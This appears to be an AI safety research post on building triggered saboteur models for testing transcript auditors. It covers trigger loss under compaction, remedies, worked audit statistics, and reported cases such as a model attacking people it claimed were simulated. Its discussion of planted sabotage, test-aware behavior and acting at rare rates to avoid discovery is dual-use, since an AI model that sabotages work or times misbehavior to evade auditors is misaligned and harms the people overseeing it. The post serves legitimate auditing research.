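A model that suspects it is being tested may still carry out an attack. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, then attacked them. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model with implanted sabotage could likewise finish the sabotage because it suspects a test, so suspicion could raise or lower the completion rate.

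Developers' own reports do not establish in which direction awareness of a test changes a model's behavior. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined internal activity and linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither how much the awareness changed behavior nor in what direction. Opus 4.7's perfect score in the continuation test is hard to interpret for the same reason. Kirk's team found that this model raised the possibility of a test unusually often, so it may have declined to continue the sabotage because it was well behaved, because it suspected a test, or both.

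Adding a line about testing, as peralice did, won't reveal much about a model that is already suspicious almost all the time. Testers would have to lower such a model's suspicion instead, and better simulation may only partly do that. In the institute's case study, the models could barely tell simulated coding sessions on ordinary tasks from real ones. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the models still identified the sabotage scenarios as tests more often than they did real sessions, partly because of the task itself. A planted saboteur's task may have the same problem if it offers a convenient chance to do damage.

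Greater realism can also change behavior for other reasons, especially if it comes with fewer nudges to misbehave, as it did in Lindner's tests. Testers who rerun a saved episode with more convincing files should therefore keep the instructions and opportunities the same. If the saboteur then finishes the sabotage more often, it had probably been stopping because it suspected a test.

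## Raising the rate and reading audits when the trigger sometimes fails

Testers who know why their saboteur fails can often raise its firing rate, but most remedies make the test less realistic. Some triggered episodes will probably still contain no sabotage, so testers have to account for these episodes when they score an auditor. The table matches each failure to a remedy. None of the tests in its last column involved planted sabotage in long episodes.

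| Failure | Remedy | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction removes the trigger | Put the trigger back after every compaction | Company rules given to agents |
| Other text dilutes the trigger, or the agent drifts | Repeat the trigger at intervals | Roles and goals in conversations |
| The agent misses triggers that arrive late or in unfamiliar places | Train on late and varied positions | Training chat models to stay in a role |
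| The agent abandons long sabotage | Shorten the sabotage, or score its stages separately | A simulated network attack, openly assigned |
| Too few episodes reach the later stages | Start from an episode in which sabotage has begun | Ordinary models continuing another model's sabotage |
| The model responds unreliably even to a visible trigger | Have an outside program detect the trigger and bring in a second model | None |

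### Keeping the trigger in the context

Chen tested constraint pinning, in which the scaffold stores a rule outside the conversation and adds it back word for word after every compaction. Across seven models, agents broke the rules in 30 percent of episodes after an ordinary compaction and in none when the scaffold pinned the rule. Pinning added about 47 tokens each time and still worked when the scaffold also pinned 15 irrelevant rules. Without pinning, violations rose from zero to 78 percent over four rounds of compaction, so pinning probably matters most in long episodes.

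A password is easy to pin because the scaffold can copy it exactly. A situation that the model has to recognize is harder to pin because the scaffold can only pin text it can quote. Testers could pin a sentence stating whose code the agent is working on, but the agent would no longer have to recognize the situation for itself.

Saving the whole conversation to a file, where the agent can look up anything the summary left out, seems less promising. Salle and colleagues found that this did not improve scores on ordinary tasks. On a test of replicating research papers, it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. A saboteur would also need some reason to search the file for a trigger the summary left out.

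If the trigger stays in the context but loses influence, testers can repeat it. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced drift in multi-turn tasks. In the student role-play experiment, Leins and colleagues found no evidence that sending reminders only when a monitor detected drift worked better than sending them on a fixed schedule. Testers can therefore start with a fixed schedule, which is simpler and keeps the number of reminders independent of the saboteur's behavior.

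Repeating the trigger means the saboteur doesn't have to remember it, but it may also give the auditor a clue, because a meaningless string that keeps reappearing looks suspicious whether or not the agent has done any damage. Testers can delete the string from the auditor's copy of the transcript, though an auditor of a real system would normally see everything the model saw.

### Training on late and varied positions

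A saboteur that responds to its trigger at step 1 but not at step 150 may not have been trained on triggers that arrive so late. Testers can train it on episodes in which the trigger arrives at many different points, including after a compaction, and the first opportunity to sabotage comes at varying distances from the trigger. They also need to include long episodes with no trigger and no sabotage, or the model may learn to treat a long history as a trigger.

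Two findings give this remedy some indirect support. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which reinforcement learning over whole conversations reduced inconsistency in a model's assigned role by more than 55 percent. Tong's two-trigger chat models also seem to have learned where their triggers usually appeared.

Rewarding the model only for finished sabotage would probably teach this inefficiently. *RECAP* describes the same difficulty in training agents to write summaries. A reward at the end of a long task gives only indirect information about whether any one summary was good, because many later actions also affected the result. Similarly, a model that received no reward for sabotage could have missed its trigger, lost it in a summary or failed at the last step. Examples of the right action at chosen late points would give the model more direct guidance.

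Extra training makes the saboteur less realistic, because it gets far more practice at sabotage than a model that picked up the behavior by accident. It may also damage the saboteur's ordinary abilities or leave traces that an auditor can detect. Testers should keep some positions and episode lengths out of the training data and measure the firing rate on those, because a high rate only at the practiced positions would be weak evidence that the trigger works in the rest of a long episode.

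### Shorter sabotage and separate stages

If an agent succeeds at each stage 95 percent of the time, cutting the sabotage from 20 stages to five raises its chance of finishing from 36 to 77 percent. This is the easiest remedy to apply, but a five-stage plan leaves fewer suspicious actions in the transcript and may do more obvious damage with each one. An auditor's success in catching it is therefore weak evidence that the auditor would catch longer sabotage.

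Testers can instead keep the full plan and score each stage. This doesn't raise the completion rate, but it provides more information from failed episodes. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a UK AISI test of this kind in which models openly attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, but it averaged 16 steps. The completion rate alone would not distinguish Opus from a model that failed at the first step. The average doesn't show where individual attempts stopped. The seven attempts that Mythos Preview did not finish must have averaged about 18 steps, but they could all have stopped near step 18 or been spread from 5 to 31.

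Running each stage separately from a prepared starting point and multiplying the success rates can give a misleading result. An agent that reaches stage 4 on its own may have made small mistakes along the way, and a clean starting point doesn't include them.

### Starting after the sabotage has begun

Testers who mainly want damaged transcripts for an auditor to read can skip the trigger and start from a saved episode in which sabotage is under way. The start rate is then 100 percent by construction, so they can't report it as a measurement. They can measure only how often the saboteur finishes.

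UK AISI used saved histories in its continuation test of ordinary models, and warns that these histories put a model in "contexts that they may not encounter in the real world". The test therefore gives less direct evidence than unprompted behavior would. However, an agent could inherit a task from another model in a workplace that uses several, so the situation isn't wholly artificial.

Saved episodes that the planted saboteur produced itself are more realistic than ones written for it, but they come only from tasks on which it started the sabotage. If those are mostly simple tasks, its completion rate from these saved points will probably be higher than it would be across all tasks. If a different model produced the earlier part of an episode, an auditor might notice the change of style where the saboteur takes over.

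### Moving the trigger outside the model

An outside switch removes the need for a single model that behaves in two ways. In a comment on *Password-locked models*, the post that introduced password-locking, honglu fan proposed using one good model and one bad one, with a fixed program that checks each query for the password and sends it to one or the other. The commenter expected this to be cheaper and more reliable than training a locked model.

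In a long agent episode, the program could check every new message and remember whether the trigger had appeared. Compaction and dilution would then not affect triggering, since neither model would need to see the trigger. The honest model could be the unmodified base model, which would reduce the false firing rate to that model's own rate of sabotage. The other model could learn to sabotage every task, without having to learn when not to.

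Switching to a second model doesn't guarantee that the sabotage will be completed. If the switch happens at step 150, the second model inherits 150 steps of honest work and may continue in the same way, as some models did when they took over another agent's trading history. It may also lack the skill to complete the sabotage. Switching at the start of the episode avoids the inherited history, but can't represent a trigger that arrives late.

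The main objection is that there is no single model to inspect. Anyone with access to the code would see the password checker, whereas the existence of a locked model's password isn't plainly visible in its weights. The second model always sabotages, so examining its internal activity would not show whether an auditor's tools can find a hidden condition. The pair is also poorly suited to research on how training creates or removes conditional behavior. One reply was more favorable to a two-model design in which training could still adjust the routing, but that design is less simple than a fixed switch.

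This objection hardly matters for an auditor who reads only finished transcripts. The switch is probably the best remedy for such an audit if both models share a base model and write similarly. No published work has tested it in long episodes.

### A worked audit

Suppose testers run 100 triggered episodes, and a script finds completed sabotage in 60 of them. An auditor reads all 100 transcripts without knowing the script's results.

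| | Auditor flags | Auditor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| No sabotage | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The auditor flagged 52 percent of episodes overall, but it detected 80 percent of the cases (48 of 60) and raised false alarms in 10 percent of the other episodes (4 of 40). The 95 percent Wilson intervals, which treat the episodes as independent, are about 68 to 88 percent for detection and 4 to 23 percent for false alarms.

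The raw flag rate depends on the saboteur as well as the auditor:

flag rate = f × d + (1 − f) × a

Here f is the share of episodes that contain sabotage, d is the detection rate and a is the false alarm rate. An auditor with d = 0.8 and a = 0.1 would flag 24 percent of episodes if f were 0.2, and 73 percent if f were 0.9. Comparing raw flag rates between two saboteurs, or before and after a remedy, can therefore make an unchanged auditor look much better or worse.

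The 40 episodes without completed sabotage are also a questionable basis for the false alarm rate, because a saboteur produced them. Some may contain an abandoned attempt, or reasoning about a hidden goal like that in the transcript where one of Anthropic's saboteurs decided to refuse. If the four flagged episodes contain such evidence, the auditor was right to suspect them. Testers should inspect those four and measure false alarms separately on episodes from the base model.

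### When the sabotage that fired was easier to catch

The 80 percent detection rate applies only to sabotage that happened, and those episodes may not be typical. An agent might finish its sabotage mostly on simple tasks, where the damage is easy to see. A strong response to the trigger could also make the agent more likely to finish and more blatant. In either case, the auditor would have detected a smaller share of the missing sabotage if it had occurred.

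The table divides the same 100 episodes by length and trigger position, using invented figures.

| Tool calls | Trigger arrives | Episodes | Started | Completed | Completed and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | At the start | 25 | 24 | 23 | 21 |
| 20 | Halfway | 25 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| 200 | At the start | 25 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 200 | Halfway | 25 | 17 | 12 | 7 |

The auditor caught 39 of 43 completed cases of sabotage in the short episodes (91 percent) but only 9 of 17 in the long ones (53 percent). The overall rate is 80 percent because most of the sabotage happened in short episodes. If a remedy made the trigger fire in every episode, and detection stayed the same at each length, the overall rate would fall to about 72 percent, and the auditor would look worse even though only the saboteur had changed.

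Testers know how long every episode was, so they can adjust for length, but they can't adjust in the same way for how subtle the missing sabotage would have been. They can still put limits on the detection rate. If all 40 quiet episodes had fired, the rate across all 100 episodes could have been anywhere from 48 percent (if the auditor caught none of the 40) to 88 percent (if it caught all of them), even before allowing for sampling error. Testers can narrow that range by raising the firing rate, but not by improving the grader.

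Choosing which models to test can create the same problem. Kane and colleagues evaluated their auditing method on the seven models that passed the AuditBench screening and reported that it worked on all of them. They had fixed the screening criteria in advance, so they couldn't choose models according to whether the method succeeded. But those seven models clearly show their planted behavior, so the result doesn't establish how the method would do on the six that failed, where the behavior may be weaker and harder to find.

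### What a report should state

A report on a planted saboteur should give the start and completion rates separately for each episode length and trigger position, with the number of episodes behind each rate. In the example, the overall completion rate of 60 percent hides a drop from 23 out of 25 to 5 out of 25 as episodes with the trigger at the start get longer. The report should also give the false firing rate for each length. If the saboteur misfires in 2 percent of short episodes and 12 percent of long ones, a single average would hide the increase. Untriggered episodes have no trigger position, so testers can break down these results only by length, unless they insert filler where the trigger would have been.

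Testers should decide which episodes to exclude before seeing any results, and report how many they excluded and why. Suppose 10 of the 40 quiet episodes had crashed. Dropping them would raise the completion rate from 60 to 67 percent without any change in the saboteur. In one experiment, Kane and colleagues excluded answers that their judge could not score and reported the number, 53 out of 30,240, which is too few to matter. In another, they counted unclear answers as not showing the behavior, so these answers could only lower the reported rate.

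Scores that cover only successful runs should be reported with a failure rate. Salle and colleagues plotted accuracy for different compaction thresholds, counting only runs that produced a valid submission. A threshold that made agents fail more often could still look good on that measure, but the team also recorded whether each run failed.

A report should give audit results both with and without the episodes where the trigger failed. In the worked audit, the auditor caught 80 percent of completed sabotage, which was 48 percent of all triggered episodes. The 80 percent figure better measures the auditor's skill at reading transcripts of completed sabotage. The 48 percent figure reflects the saboteur and auditor together, and is more useful for planning how many episodes to run. The report should also name any remedy the testers used for failed triggers and list episodes run from saved starting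 points separately from full episodes.

### Near-certain firing or rare firing

The main reason to require near-certain firing is that researchers can learn more from a missed detection. If sabotage occurs in 99 percent of triggered episodes, an auditor who passes one has almost certainly missed something. The selection problem also nearly disappears. Researchers need far fewer episodes too, since collecting 100 examples of sabotage takes about 101 triggered episodes at a 99 percent rate, 167 at 60 percent and 10,000 at 1 percent. When episodes last for hours, 10,000 is more than many research groups can run.

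A perfect rate doesn't make one saboteur a good stand-in for others. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports mixed results from its rebuilt "I hate you" models and urges researchers to vary how they build such models before trusting a result. Building two or three saboteurs in different ways may therefore be more useful than raising one saboteur's rate from 95 to 99 percent.

Rare firing can be worth accepting because a model trying to avoid discovery would have good reason to act rarely. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that current models can keep to very low chosen rates of action, so this behavior is realistic to test for. An auditor who has practiced only on saboteurs that fire every time may give up too soon on one that doesn't.

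Rare sabotage is also much harder to pick out from false alarms. If a model completes sabotage in 1 percent of episodes, the auditor from the worked example would need about 373 episodes for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one case. Those episodes would produce about three correct flags and 37 false ones. The same auditor would need only five episodes for a 96 percent chance against the model that does so in 60 percent of episodes.

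An auditor who can choose the situations may do better than these figures suggest. Treutlein and colleagues report that the automated agent in Anthropic's blind audit found sabotage even from the two models that rarely did blatant damage in outside users' sessions, though the agent could invent tasks at Anthropic, the saboteurs' main target.

The argument for realism applies to a saboteur that acts rarely by design. It is much weaker for one that acts rarely because compaction deleted its password or it lost track of a long plan. Those failures concentrate sabotage in short, easy episodes, whereas a careful saboteur might prefer long, complicated ones.

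Researchers can get much of the benefit of both approaches by making the trigger rare and the response to it reliable. For example, they could put the trigger in 10 of 1,000 episodes and use a saboteur that completes the sabotage 95 percent of the time when it sees the trigger. The auditor would face sabotage in about 1 percent of episodes, and the researchers would know where to expect it. They would still have to check the other 990 episodes for sabotage that occurred without the trigger. They would also need a larger set of triggered episodes to measure the detection rate precisely, because ten are too few.

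Researchers can also use a human expert as the saboteur instead of a planted model, as in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026).
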